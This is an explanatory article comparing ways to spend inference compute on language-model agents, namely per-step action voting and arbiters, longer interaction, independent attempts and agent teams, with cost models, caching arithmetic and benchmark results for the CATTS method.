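# Scaling AI agents at inference: search over actions, number of agents and environment interactions compared

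## The agent loop and the ways to spend more compute on it

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop within an environment, such as a website, a code repository or a search engine. It reads a description of the environment, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until it declares the task done or reaches a limit. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further. They can also leave the model unchanged and let it use more test-time compute, which is the computation a trained model does while it is running.

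A model that answers a single question can use extra test-time compute to reason longer or to write several answers, from which one is chosen. An agent makes a series of decisions and gets feedback after each, so extra compute can also go toward more decisions or more agents.

### One booking, step by step

A user might ask an agent to find and book a double room in Lisbon for the nights of 14 and 15 March, below 150 euros a night, with free cancellation and good reviews. The agent starts with the text of the request and the opening page of a booking site. The information it receives about the page is called an observation, and its form varies between agents. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), Shen, Bai and colleagues gave their agent the page's address, a structured text list of its elements, and a screenshot with a label on each element the agent could use. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for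 WebAgents* (2026), Lee, Erdogan and colleagues supplied a cleaned-up version of the page's HTML.

An action is one operation from a fixed set. Shen and colleagues allowed six: click, type, scroll, go back, run a web search, and stop with an answer. *EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allows twelve, including hovering, pressing key combinations and switching between browser tabs. A step is one action and the observation that follows it, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at the task. In the hotel task, the agent might enter the city, enter the dates, search, open a hotel, read its cancellation terms, go back, open another, choose a room and confirm. The trajectory ends when the agent issues the stop action or reaches its step limit. In both web-agent set-ups, the attempt then scores 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise.

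Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three short equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ),  *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the history at step *t*. At the start, it contains only the task. The model, π, turns the history into an action *a*ₜ, and the environment, *E*, turns the action into an observation *o*ₜ. The sign ⊕ means the program appends the action and observation to the history before the next step.

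The history cannot grow indefinitely because a language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The limit is called the context window. Anthropic's *context windows* documentation defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Web pages are long, so Shen and colleagues kept only the three most recent observations in the context window, along with the complete list of past actions. By its tenth step, an agent built this way still has a record that it opened the first hotel, but it no longer has the page showing that hotel's price.

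In a commercial product the loop is an ordinary program. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation sends the history to the model, Claude, runs any actions the reply requests, sends back the results, and repeats. It stops when a reply requests no action or after ten rounds, a default limit that developers can change and that prevents an endless loop from running up an unexpected bill. One reply may request several actions, such as clicking on the search field, typing a city name, and taking a screenshot. The program carries them out in order and halts at the first failure. This example involves three actions but only one model call, so papers can report different lengths for the same task depending on which they count.

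The agent never sees the whole of its environment. Yu and colleagues separate the observation, which represents the current page, from the state, which also takes in the databases behind the site. Whether a given hotel has a room free on 14 March is part of the state, and it stays hidden until the agent enters the dates. Kim and colleagues build a definition on this. They count a task as agentic if

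(*R*ᵢₙₜ − *R*ₒₙₑ) / *R*ᵢₙₜ > δ

where *R*ᵢₙₜ is the expected score of the best strategy that may act and observe, *R*ₒₙₑ is the expected score of the best strategy that must answer in a single pass, and δ is a threshold that depends on the task. A model that has to reply at once, with no access to the site, books no room at all, so for the hotel task the ratio is 1. For a school arithmetic problem it would be close to 0.

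Mistakes also do more harm when an agent acts in sequence. Lee and colleagues point out that one poor decision can leave the agent in a state it cannot recover from, and that small error rates at each step add up over a long task. For example, an agent that books a non-refundable room for the wrong week cannot undo the mistake by reasoning well afterwards.

### Where the extra compute can go

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines a "scaling dimension" as any setting that directly determines how much computation a method uses at inference. For agents, the usual term is "axis". Suppose the booking agent has reached a results page listing thirty hotels and must decide what to do next.

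The agent could think longer before it clicks. Most agents write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each action, and a developer can lengthen it. Shen and colleagues let their agent finish its reasoning and then prompted it one to four times to wait and think again. On the results page, an agent that reasons for longer might notice that the listed prices leave out the city tax, but the extra reasoning doesn't change the page.

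It could compare several clicks and make one of them, which is action search. The model receives the same history five times, and because its output is partly random, it may propose "sort by review score" three times, the free-cancellation filter once, and the first hotel in the list once. A selector then has to pick. In the simplest version that Lee and colleagues describe, a small extra model call first merges proposals that mean the same thing in different words. The program then computes each action's share of the votes,

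*p*ₜ(*a*) = *n*ₜ(*a*) / *N*

where *n*ₜ(*a*) is the number of proposals for action *a* and *N* is the number of proposals in all. Sorting by review score gets 3/5 and wins. Another of their selectors is an arbiter, a further call to the model that reads the candidates and chooses among them. Developers can spend more on the arbiter too, by asking it several times and taking a vote on its verdicts. Yu and colleagues go further and search a tree of possible continuations before the agent commits to an action.

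An agent can also use more compute by taking more steps. For example, it might look at six hotels instead of two, read the reviews, check the dates at each, and go back when one is full. Its interaction budget is the maximum number of steps or tool calls it may use in one trajectory. A larger budget has no effect if the agent stops early. Shen and colleagues, for example, allowed 30 steps on tasks that mostly need about six. Experimenters therefore often intervene when the agent tries to finish. Shen and colleagues told it to reconsider whether the task was complete. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, replaced the attempt to finish with an instruction to continue, until the accumulated text reached a set length. They measured the budget in tokens of context, while Shen and colleagues counted steps.

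The developer could also run several independent attempts, each of which starts the whole booking over in a separate session and shares no information with the others. Five attempts may end with three different hotels, and a selector chooses which result to keep. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, even if the selector doesn't choose it, is called pass@*k*, and it is an upper limit on how often the selector can succeed. Unlike repeated attempts at a written answer, repeated bookings can have unwanted effects, since five agents that all press "confirm" make five reservations. To avoid this, the attempts must either stop before the irreversible action or each run in their own copy of the environment. Copying is easy with a test site on a researcher's server but often impossible with a live one.

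Finally, several agents could share the job as an agent team. One looks at hotels near the centre, another covers the rest of the city, a third reads cancellation terms, and they exchange messages or write to a common file. This spreads the reading over several context windows, so no single agent has to hold thirty hotel pages. But as Kim and colleagues observe, each agent must compress what it knows into messages, which loses detail. For example, the agent reading cancellation terms may report "refundable" and leave out "until 1 March".

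A developer can combine these methods, for example by running five independent attempts of forty steps each and choosing the action at every step by a vote among five candidates.

Terminology varies across the literature. Li, Ming and colleagues use "sequential scaling" for a longer trajectory and "parallel scaling" for independent attempts. In work on single answers, "sequential" often describes a model revising an earlier answer without an environment. The term "number of agents" is the most confusing.

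### Two meanings of "number of agents"

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, asked a model the same question *N* times and took a majority vote over the answers. For tasks such as writing code, where two answers seldom match word for word, they scored each answer by its total similarity to all the others and kept the highest-scoring one. They called each sample an agent. The samples exchange no messages, and when each is a single call to the model, they don't interact with an environment either. In the terms used above, such samples are independent attempts at a one-step task.

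By contrast, the agents in *Two Heads are Better Than One* (2025), by Jin, Peng and colleagues, talk to one another. A recruiter names experts suited to the problem. The experts propose a solution and criticise it over several rounds, an executor runs code if needed, and an evaluator reviews the outcome and may send it back. Jin and colleagues add a "CEO" agent that decides whether to accept the solution or continue, how many agents to involve, and how many tokens each may use. The standard configuration has five agents, and any extra agents join the same discussion, which still produces one answer.

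Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, put both meanings into one formula. Let a budget pay for *B* agents that each run for the same fixed time, and group them into teams of size *k*. The budget then buys

*N* = *B* / *k*

separate results to choose from. With *B* = 100 and *k* = 1, a hundred agents each book a hotel alone and the selector has a hundred bookings in front of it. With *k* = 100, they form one team and produce one booking, so there is nothing to select. With *k* = 10 there are ten teams and ten bookings. Enlarging a team can improve the one result it delivers, but it does not add a second. All three arrangements are "a hundred agents", and they depend on different things: independent attempts on a selector that recognises a good booking, a single team on whether its members pass on what they find.

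Teams of agents can be organised in different ways. Wang and colleagues' teams are mostly flat. Each agent has its own workspace and context, any agent can read and post notes in a shared forum, and nobody assigns the work. Kim and colleagues classify teams by which agents can message each other. In a centralised system an orchestrator directs the other agents, in a decentralised one every agent can message every other, and a hybrid has an orchestrator plus some direct exchange between its members.

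Their list of multi-agent systems also includes an "independent" type, whose agents never communicate, so it is not a team by the definitions above. It also differs from the usual form of independent attempts, because the program that collects the outputs joins them together without voting on them or comparing them. In the hotel example, it would return five recommendations, one after another. A poor score for this type is therefore weak evidence against running five attempts and choosing well among them.

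### Where the comparison came from

Researchers first studied test-time scaling systematically for single answers. In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how much a fixed amount of inference compute could improve a model's response to a hard prompt (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*). Brown and colleagues, whose work Xia and colleagues summarise, studied how the chance of at least one correct answer changes with the number of samples.

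The comparison between axes for scaling agents dates to June 2025, when Shen and colleagues briefly reviewed earlier work. They wrote that *EXACT* scaled up the search for each action, Jin and colleagues scaled the number of agents, and other work scaled the number of verifiers, the models that check an answer. None of this work had studied the effect of giving an agent more time to act, and Shen and colleagues proposed this as a separate axis called interaction scaling.

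The experiments in the three works that Shen and colleagues listed had little in common. Yu and colleagues tested web and computer tasks, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Jin and colleagues tested mathematics, science questions, writing and short programs, but no web tasks. By "number of agents" they mean the size of a team whose members communicate. On web tasks, Shen and colleagues compared more interaction with longer thinking and with voting over sampled actions, and did not test tree search or a team of agents. Their passage lists the options but doesn't show how the three would compare on the same tasks with the same model.

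They argue for interaction because a further step gives the agent new information, whereas "thinking for longer simply reorganizes information that the agent already has". In the equations of the loop, every chain of thought and every sampled click at step *t* starts from the same history *h*ₜ, and no amount of either changes what *h*ₜ contains. If the results page does not show whether a hotel is full on 14 March, the agent cannot find out by sampling a thousand candidate clicks from that page, but it can by clicking on the hotel with the dates entered.

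This argument has limits, because sometimes the agent only needs to reorganise information it already has. If the page states that the price excludes tax and the agent has overlooked it, rereading the same text is enough. Some extra steps also add no information. When Shen and colleagues told their agent to check again, it sometimes just restated its answer, which is only more thinking. Most of the mathematics problems that Jin and colleagues used contain all the necessary information from the start, so there is no new observation to gain.

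Other methods besides a long trajectory also gather new observations. A tree search reads a new page when it carries out a candidate action to see where it leads. Five independent attempts visit five sets of hotels, and a team may visit more. The methods differ in where the observations end up. Independent attempts don't share theirs, so an agent that finds the best hotel cannot tell another that is about to book a worse one. Agents in a team share summaries. In a single long trajectory, every page the agent has read can inform its next click, as long as the page still fits in the context window.

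## Counting the cost, and what a simple model predicts

All of these methods make the agent call its model more often, so the simplest measure of cost is the number of model calls:

calls = *K* × *H* × *N*

*K* is the number of attempts, *H* is the number of steps in each attempt, and *N* is the number of candidate actions the model proposes at each step. Five attempts at the hotel booking, each with forty steps and three candidates per step, take 5 × 40 × 3 = 600 calls. If the selector is also a model, it adds more calls. The total for a team is the sum of its members' calls.

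Doubling any of the three factors doubles the number of calls, but it doesn't always double the cost, because later calls in a trajectory are longer than early ones.

### Rereading the history

Each call sends the model the whole history again. Suppose the instructions take up *s* tokens and each step adds *g* more. Call number *t* then reads *s* + (*t* − 1)*g* tokens, and a trajectory of *H* steps reads

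*sH* + *gH*(*H* − 1)/2 ≈ *gH*²/2

tokens in total when *H* is large. Doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input, while doubling the attempts only doubles it.

The formula fits real trajectories well. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, collected trajectories from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents resolve reported issues in Python software. The average trajectory ran for 40 steps and ended at 48,400 tokens, of which 4,400 were instructions, so each step added about 1,100 tokens. The formula gives 1.04 million input tokens, and Xiao and colleagues counted 1.0 million. At 80 steps the same agent would read 3.8 million tokens, compared with 2.1 million for two separate attempts of 40 steps.

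Sampling *N* candidate actions at each step multiplies the input by *N*, but the input still grows with the number of steps in the same way, because every candidate starts from the same history and only the chosen action is added to it. Dropping old material from the history slows this growth. Shen and colleagues' web agent keeps only three page observations, so it reads little more at step 30 than at step 10.

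### What caching changes

Much of the rereading is cheap. When a call begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored processing of that text and charge less for it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one call as

*C* = *rR* + *wW* + *uU* + *oO*

The capital letters are the numbers of tokens the call reads from the cache (*R*), writes to it (*W*), takes in without caching (*U*) and produces as output (*O*). The small letters are the prices per token. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page, a million tokens of Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 as ordinary input, $10 to write to the cache, $0.20 to read from it and $40 as output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, except that cached input costs $0.40. Reading a token from the cache therefore costs a fortieth of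 the ordinary input price for Claude Fable 5.2 and a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The table below applies the Fable 5.2 prices to the average trajectory from Xiao and colleagues, in which the model wrote 13,700 tokens. This illustration leaves out selectors and assumes the cache never expires.

| Method | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 40 steps | 1.0 million | $8.84 | $1.22 |
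| Two candidates at each of 40 steps | 2.1 million | $17.67 | $1.97 |
| Two attempts of 40 steps | 2.1 million | $17.67 | $2.44 |
| One attempt of 80 steps | 3.8 million | $31.78 | $2.76 |

Doubling the steps multiplies the bill by 3.6 without caching and by 2.3 with caching, and the latter is slightly more than the increase from a second attempt. A second candidate is the cheapest addition because its history is already in the cache. Caching makes the quadratic term's coefficient much smaller but doesn't remove the term, and in this example cache reads overtake all the other charges a little after 200 steps.

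In records of real use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, Park and colleagues found that cache reads made up to 73% of the cost of long sessions. Among runs with similar amounts of context, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much, because each new call rereads the whole context. An agent that requests five independent file reads in one reply incurs the cost of rereading once instead of five times.

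Caching saves more computation when a method's calls share more text. Independent attempts share only the instructions. *SWE-Replay* (2026) starts new attempts from intermediate steps of old ones, so they share a long opening, and a raw token count doesn't reflect the saving. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured cache hit rates of up to 99% in Claude Code and 1% or less in a research application that rearranges its context at each turn. Caching therefore removes almost none of the quadratic growth in the research application's computation.

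Caching also complicates the obvious remedy of deleting old material, because the provider can reuse the stored text only up to the first change. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a break-even rule. Deleting *B* tokens pays if

*ncB* > (1 − *c*)*S*

where *n* is the number of calls still to come, *c* the price of a cached token relative to a fresh one, and *S* the number of tokens after the deletion, which the model must process afresh. In their example, deleting a 1,000-token output with 5,000 tokens after it takes 45 further calls to break even at *c* = 0.1. At Fable 5.2's ratio of 0.025 it would take 195. When Yang and colleagues hid all but the ten latest observations from the open model Qwen3.6-27B, they saved 19% with no cache discount and spent 116% more with cached tokens at a tenth of the price. Part of the trouble was that agents responded to missing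 information by running longer.

A matched budget, which allows each method the same amount of some resource, is therefore ambiguous when it is set in tokens. In the coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyses, cache reads were 94.75% of all tokens and output was 0.36%. Counting every token equally penalises long trajectories heavily, while counting only output ignores all their rereading.

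### Tool fees and a single price

Searches and rented machines cost money too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, put tokens and tools into one figure, the unified cost of answering a question *x* with a strategy π:

*C*(*x*; π) = *c*ₜₒₖₑₙ(*x*; π) + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*x*; π) · *P*ᵢ

The first term is the cost of tokens at the provider's prices, with cached tokens charged at their own rate. In the sum, *c*ᵢ is the number of times the agent used tool *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the price of one use. Their agents had a search engine and a tool for reading web pages, each priced at a flat $0.001 per call. Tool calls also add to the first term, because the model has to read the text they return.

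The formula measures what an agent spent, which can be far less than its budget. With a limit of 100 searches per question, a standard agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.2 searches and 1.4 page visits per question, at a cost of 9.9 cents, including about 1.6 cents in tool fees. Plotting the search limit instead of the actual number of searches would overstate how much the agent searched about sevenfold.

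Expressing each method's cost in dollars makes different methods comparable, but the result depends on the prices used. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, ten times the rate that Liu and colleagues assumed. At that price, the 14.2 searches would cost 14 cents, more than the 8.3 cents for the agent's tokens. A method that thinks more and searches less would therefore look better than it did in 2025.

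The formula also omits the cost of the machines on which agents run code. OpenAI charges $0.03 to $1.92 for 20 minutes on such a machine, depending on its memory. Chang and colleagues estimated that machine rental made up over 99% of the cost of a request for an agent that does machine-learning research. Each independent attempt needs its own machine, while candidate actions that the model proposes but the program never runs need none.

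### Waiting time

Two methods that cost the same can take very different amounts of time, because the steps of a trajectory must run in sequence, while attempts, candidates and team members can run in parallel.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) counts "critical steps", the longest chain of steps that depend on each other. For a team with a lead agent, these are the lead's own steps plus, each time it sends out a group of subagents, the steps of the subagent that takes the most. If three subagents looking at hotels need 6, 8 and 25 steps, the group adds 25 to the chain. A fourth subagent would shorten the chain only if it took over some of those 25 steps.

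The number of steps only approximates elapsed time. A group of parallel calls takes as long as its slowest call, and *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares three such calls to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which averages 4.96, while one die averages 3.5. The more the calls vary in length, the longer this delay becomes. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the time saved directly, dividing the summed duration of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. A ratio near 1 means that the team worked almost serially, however many members it had. In five of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues ran, tools and environments took up most of the time or tied with the model for the largest share.

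### A worked illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the extra calls might improve the success rate. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent chooses correctly at each step with probability 0.95, and any error ruins the attempt. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Suppose the model proposes three actions at each step and the program takes the majority. The step goes right if at least two proposals are right, which has probability

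0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275

and 0.99275²⁰ is 86%.

The same 60 calls could pay for three whole attempts. If each of *k* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p* = 0.36, at least one of *k* = 3 attempts succeeds 74% of the time, and a perfect selector would achieve that rate. A selector that picks at random gets 36%, the same as a single attempt, despite using three times as many attempts.

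The agent could also try again only when something seems wrong. Say a checker notices half of all failures and never rejects a correct result. It rejects an attempt with probability 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, so with at most three attempts the success rate is

0.36 × (1 + 0.32 + 0.32²) = 51%

and the average number of attempts is the sum in brackets, 1.42.

| Method | Success | Model calls | Assumptions beyond the common ones |
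|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 36% | 20 | None |
| Majority of three at each step | 86% | 60 | Samples at the same step err independently |
| Three attempts, perfect selector | 74% | 60 | Attempts fail independently; the selector recognises every success; each attempt has its own copy of the environment |
| Three attempts, random selector | 36% | 60 | Each attempt has its own copy of the environment |
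| Up to three attempts in sequence | 51% | 28 on average | Attempts fail independently; the checker catches half of failures and raises no false alarms; the program can undo a failed attempt |

Voting at each step does best here because it removes errors before they can ruin the attempt. If three separate attempts each go wrong once, at different steps, all three fail, but voting at each step over the same kinds of choices could have avoided every error. The gap widens as tasks get longer. At 100 steps, a single attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, three attempts with a perfect selector 1.8%, and step-by-step voting 48%.

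Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, pushed this idea to its limit on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They kept sampling until one action led every other by *k* votes. Against a single rival answer, the correct action wins such a race with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

where *p* is now the chance that one sample is right. At *p* = 0.95, a lead of three votes brings the error rate per step down from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 7,000. Each call also received only the information needed for its own step, so there was no growing history to reread.

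Meyerson and colleagues state three conditions for the method: a correct action must be likely to come up, no wrong action may be more likely, and the samples must not share their mistakes. For a booking agent, the last condition is the most likely to fail. If the model misreads a date format on the page, it will probably misread it in all three samples. If the samples share all their errors, voting leaves the success rate at 36%, so the 86% is the upper end of a range.

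The pass@*k* formula has a similar weakness. It holds for one task with a known *p*, but it overstates the result when *p* is an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for the agent and it solves the rest 72% of the time. The average is still 36%, but three attempts with a perfect selector now reach only 49%, because repetition does nothing for the impossible half. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a measured example. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. With that average, the formula predicts 96% at ten tries, but using each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

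### When retrying helps

The 51% above depends on how well the checker works. Let *d* be the chance that it notices a failure and *f* the chance that it discards a correct result. Each attempt can end in three ways. It is correct and the checker accepts it, with probability *p*(1 − *f*); it is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*); or the checker rejects it and the agent starts again. With unlimited retries the process stops at the first acceptance, so the probability of ending with a correct result is

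*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

This limit is greater than *p* exactly when *d* > *f*. If *d* = *f*, the checker rejects correct and incorrect attempts at the same rate, and the success rate stays at *p* however many times the agent retries. If *d* < *f*, retrying lowers the success rate. In the example, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0 give a limit of 53%, and three attempts already reach 51%. If the checker also rejected a fifth of correct results, the limit would drop to 47%.

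More attempts cannot lift the result above this limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for models that resample programs until one passes a set of tests. If wrong programs sometimes pass, accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many programs the model samples. When they also counted the harm of accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

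Running the attempts side by side leads to the same place. Iyengar derives the success rate of a selector that picks at random among *N* attempts its checker has accepted:

(*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*ᴺ*)

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all. The ratio *a*/*s* is the retry limit written in different symbols, and for three attempts the formula again gives 51%. Reaching 51% takes three full runs in parallel but an average of 1.42 in sequence, so the parallel approach uses about twice as many runs in exchange for a shorter worst-case wait.

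A better checker raises the limit itself. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses this in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Each check that a result passes multiplies the odds by a constant. In the example, the odds start at 0.56 and the check multiplies them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*) = 2, giving 1.12, or a 53% chance of being right. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise that chance to 69%. *Odds Law* estimates that going from 55% reliability to one error in a thousand takes about 1,400 votes, or a few dozen calls with a sufficiently discriminating checker. Independent checks are hard to find, though. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark got past at least six of eight models acting as judges.

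Of the methods compared, the worked model understates the value of long trajectories the most, because it treats each step as one more chance to fail, when an agent can also use extra steps to check its work and correct mistakes. If the agent caught and repaired half of its errors, the effective success rate per step would be 97.5%, and a single attempt would succeed 60% of the time with perhaps one or two extra steps. This is better than restarting with an equally accurate checker, because the agent keeps the work it has already done, but it works only where the agent can undo its actions.

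## Sampling several actions at each step and voting

In the worked illustration, three votes at each step raised the success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 86%, assuming independent errors. Web agents have gained much less. In tests that Lee and colleagues published in February 2026, plain voting raised success by 4.4 points on one benchmark, using nearly ten times the tokens, and lowered it on another.

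### From ten proposals to one action

Each of the model's *N* replies at a step contains new reasoning followed by one action, and most of the variety in the actions comes from the reasoning. In *State-OPD* (2026), researchers at Alibaba and three universities sampled 16 replies from the small model Qwen3-4B at each state it reached in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. All 16 actions were identical in 88.5% of states when the model kept its reasoning and rewrote only the action, compared with 44.3% when it rewrote the reasoning too.

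Lee and colleagues use an extra model call to merge equivalent proposals. It handles only text entries, searches and final answers, because their wording can vary, while two clicks on the same button already match. The call groups "N/A" with "Not found" but keeps "apple store" separate from "apple id login". Lee and colleagues instruct the model to leave doubtful cases separate.

Suppose the hotel agent samples ten actions on a results page that has a search box. Four open the first hotel, three search for "Lisbon free cancellation", two search for "free cancellation Lisbon", and one scrolls down. If the agent counts votes by exact text, it opens the first hotel, which has four votes. Grouping the two equivalent searches gives them five votes together, so the agent searches instead.

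Lee and colleagues tested grouping on GoBrowse, a set of 341 mostly short web tasks. Without grouping, the success rate fell from 83.3% with one sample to 80.1% with 32. With grouping, it was 84.5% with eight samples but fell to 82.1% with 16, so split votes caused only part of the decline.

### Results of plain voting

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, typically 8 to 12 steps long, and a program checks the outcome. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Its trajectories averaged 17.4 steps, and another model judged whether each succeeded.

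| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

If a single error made the task fail, a 38.8% success rate over ten steps would imply a 91% chance of choosing correctly at each step. Voting over five independent samples would then raise the success rate to 94%, but the measured rate was 42.4%. The token counts include the full prompt for every sample, so with caching the cost would grow more slowly with the number of samples than the table suggests.

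The gain on WebArena-Lite is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues averaged three runs of the 165 tasks, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The results for 5, 10 and 20 samples are therefore indistinguishable, and the 4.4-point rise from one sample to ten may be partly due to chance. The 7.5-point fall on Online-Mind2Web comes from a single run, but it is more than twice its standard error.

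Lee and colleagues think split votes probably caused that fall. Their grouping can split votes, because it still counts clicks on two different links to the same page as different actions. But they did not test this explanation on Online-Mind2Web, and voting can also do harm without a split vote if the action the model samples most often is wrong.

A different agent design, in which one model call wrote a plan and another chose actions to carry it out, reached the same plateau. It scored 43.2% on WebArena-Lite with eight combinations of plan and action and 43.0% with sixteen.

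### A model call that chooses

A vote only counts how many samples chose each action, while an arbiter compares the candidates using the user's request, the past actions and the current page. Lee and colleagues instructed their arbiter to prefer actions that advance the task, are possible on the page and do not repeat a failed move. It writes out its reasoning before picking a candidate. The arbiter was the same model as the agent, so any gain came from comparing the options side by side.

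On Online-Mind2Web, with five candidate actions at each step, replacing the vote with one arbiter raised success from 20.2% to 27.4% while using 8% more tokens. On WebArena-Lite, it made almost no difference (42.8% against 42.4%).

A vote among ten arbiters reached 44.6% on WebArena-Lite and 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web, using about twice as many tokens as a single arbiter. Twenty arbiters scored lower on both, at 42.0% and 29.3%. Across all sixteen combinations of 3 to 20 candidates and 1 to 20 arbiters on WebArena-Lite, success ranged from 41.2% to 45.7% with no steady trend, and chance could explain the differences. Repeated arbiters can share mistakes, just as repeated samples can. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models grading text is worth about two independent votes.

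Arbiters also overrule good decisions. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. In nine of ten samples, it proposed scrolling down, which was correct because the category was below the visible part of the page. The arbiter chose the tenth proposal, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the agent failed the task.

Lee and colleagues sorted 495 runs by how many times the arbiter overruled a vote in which the top action led by more than 70 percentage points. Runs without such an override succeeded 46.9% of the time, runs with one 36.6%, and runs with two or more 29.6%. This doesn't prove that overrides caused the failures, because long, difficult tasks give the arbiter more chances to override. A second comparison provides stronger evidence. Arbiters did 4.4 points worse than voting on tasks where the samples mostly agreed, and 4 to 6 points better on tasks with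 more disagreement.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in question answering by applying different selectors to the same candidates. When exactly one of six candidates was correct, a model acting as judge beat the majority vote by 40.1 points. When two or more were correct, the judge did 4.0 points worse than the vote. Over 81,390 sets of eight candidates, voting scored 63.8% and the judge's first choice 69.0%. Weighting each vote by the judge's ranking scored up to 71.0%, so the vote counts contained information missing from the judge's ranking.

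### Calling the arbiter only when the vote is divided

Lee and colleagues built their own method, Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling or CATTS, on this pattern. At each step the program measures how divided the vote is, and it calls the arbiter only above a threshold. One measure is the entropy of the vote,

*H*ₜ = −Σₐ *p*ₜ(*a*) log *p*ₜ(*a*)

where *p*ₜ(*a*) is again the share of votes for action *a*. Entropy is zero when all samples agree and grows as the votes spread over more actions. The other measure starts from the margin between the two leading actions,

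Δₜ = *p*ₜ(first) − *p*ₜ(second)

and uses 1 − Δₜ, so that a higher number again means more doubt. Writing *U*ₜ for whichever measure the developer picks and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

- if *U*ₜ ≤ τ, carry out the action with the most votes;
- if *U*ₜ > τ, let the arbiter choose.

In the hotel example, the search had five votes, the first hotel four and scrolling one. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

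*H* = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.94

and the margin is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so 1 − Δ = 0.9. At τ = 0.5, the default that Lee and colleagues recommend, both measures call the arbiter. It might notice that the first hotel's listing is marked non-refundable and choose the search. For the grocery shop's nine votes against one, the entropy is 0.33 and 1 − Δ is 0.2. Both fall below the threshold, and the agent scrolls down.

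The results below use five candidates per step, apart from the first row, and the best threshold for each version of CATTS.

| Method | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selector | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
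| CATTS with entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS with margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

On WebArena-Lite, the margin version of CATTS used 12% fewer tokens than voting and 8% fewer than calling an arbiter at every step. CATTS takes as many samples per step as voting and adds arbiter calls on 40% to 60% of steps, so it presumably uses fewer tokens than voting because its trajectories end sooner. The largest reported gain, 11.8 points on Online-Mind2Web, is over voting, which did worse there than a single sample. CATTS scored about 9 points higher than a single sample on each benchmark, using 4.2 times as many tokens on WebArena-Lite and 5.5 times as many on Online-Mind2Web.

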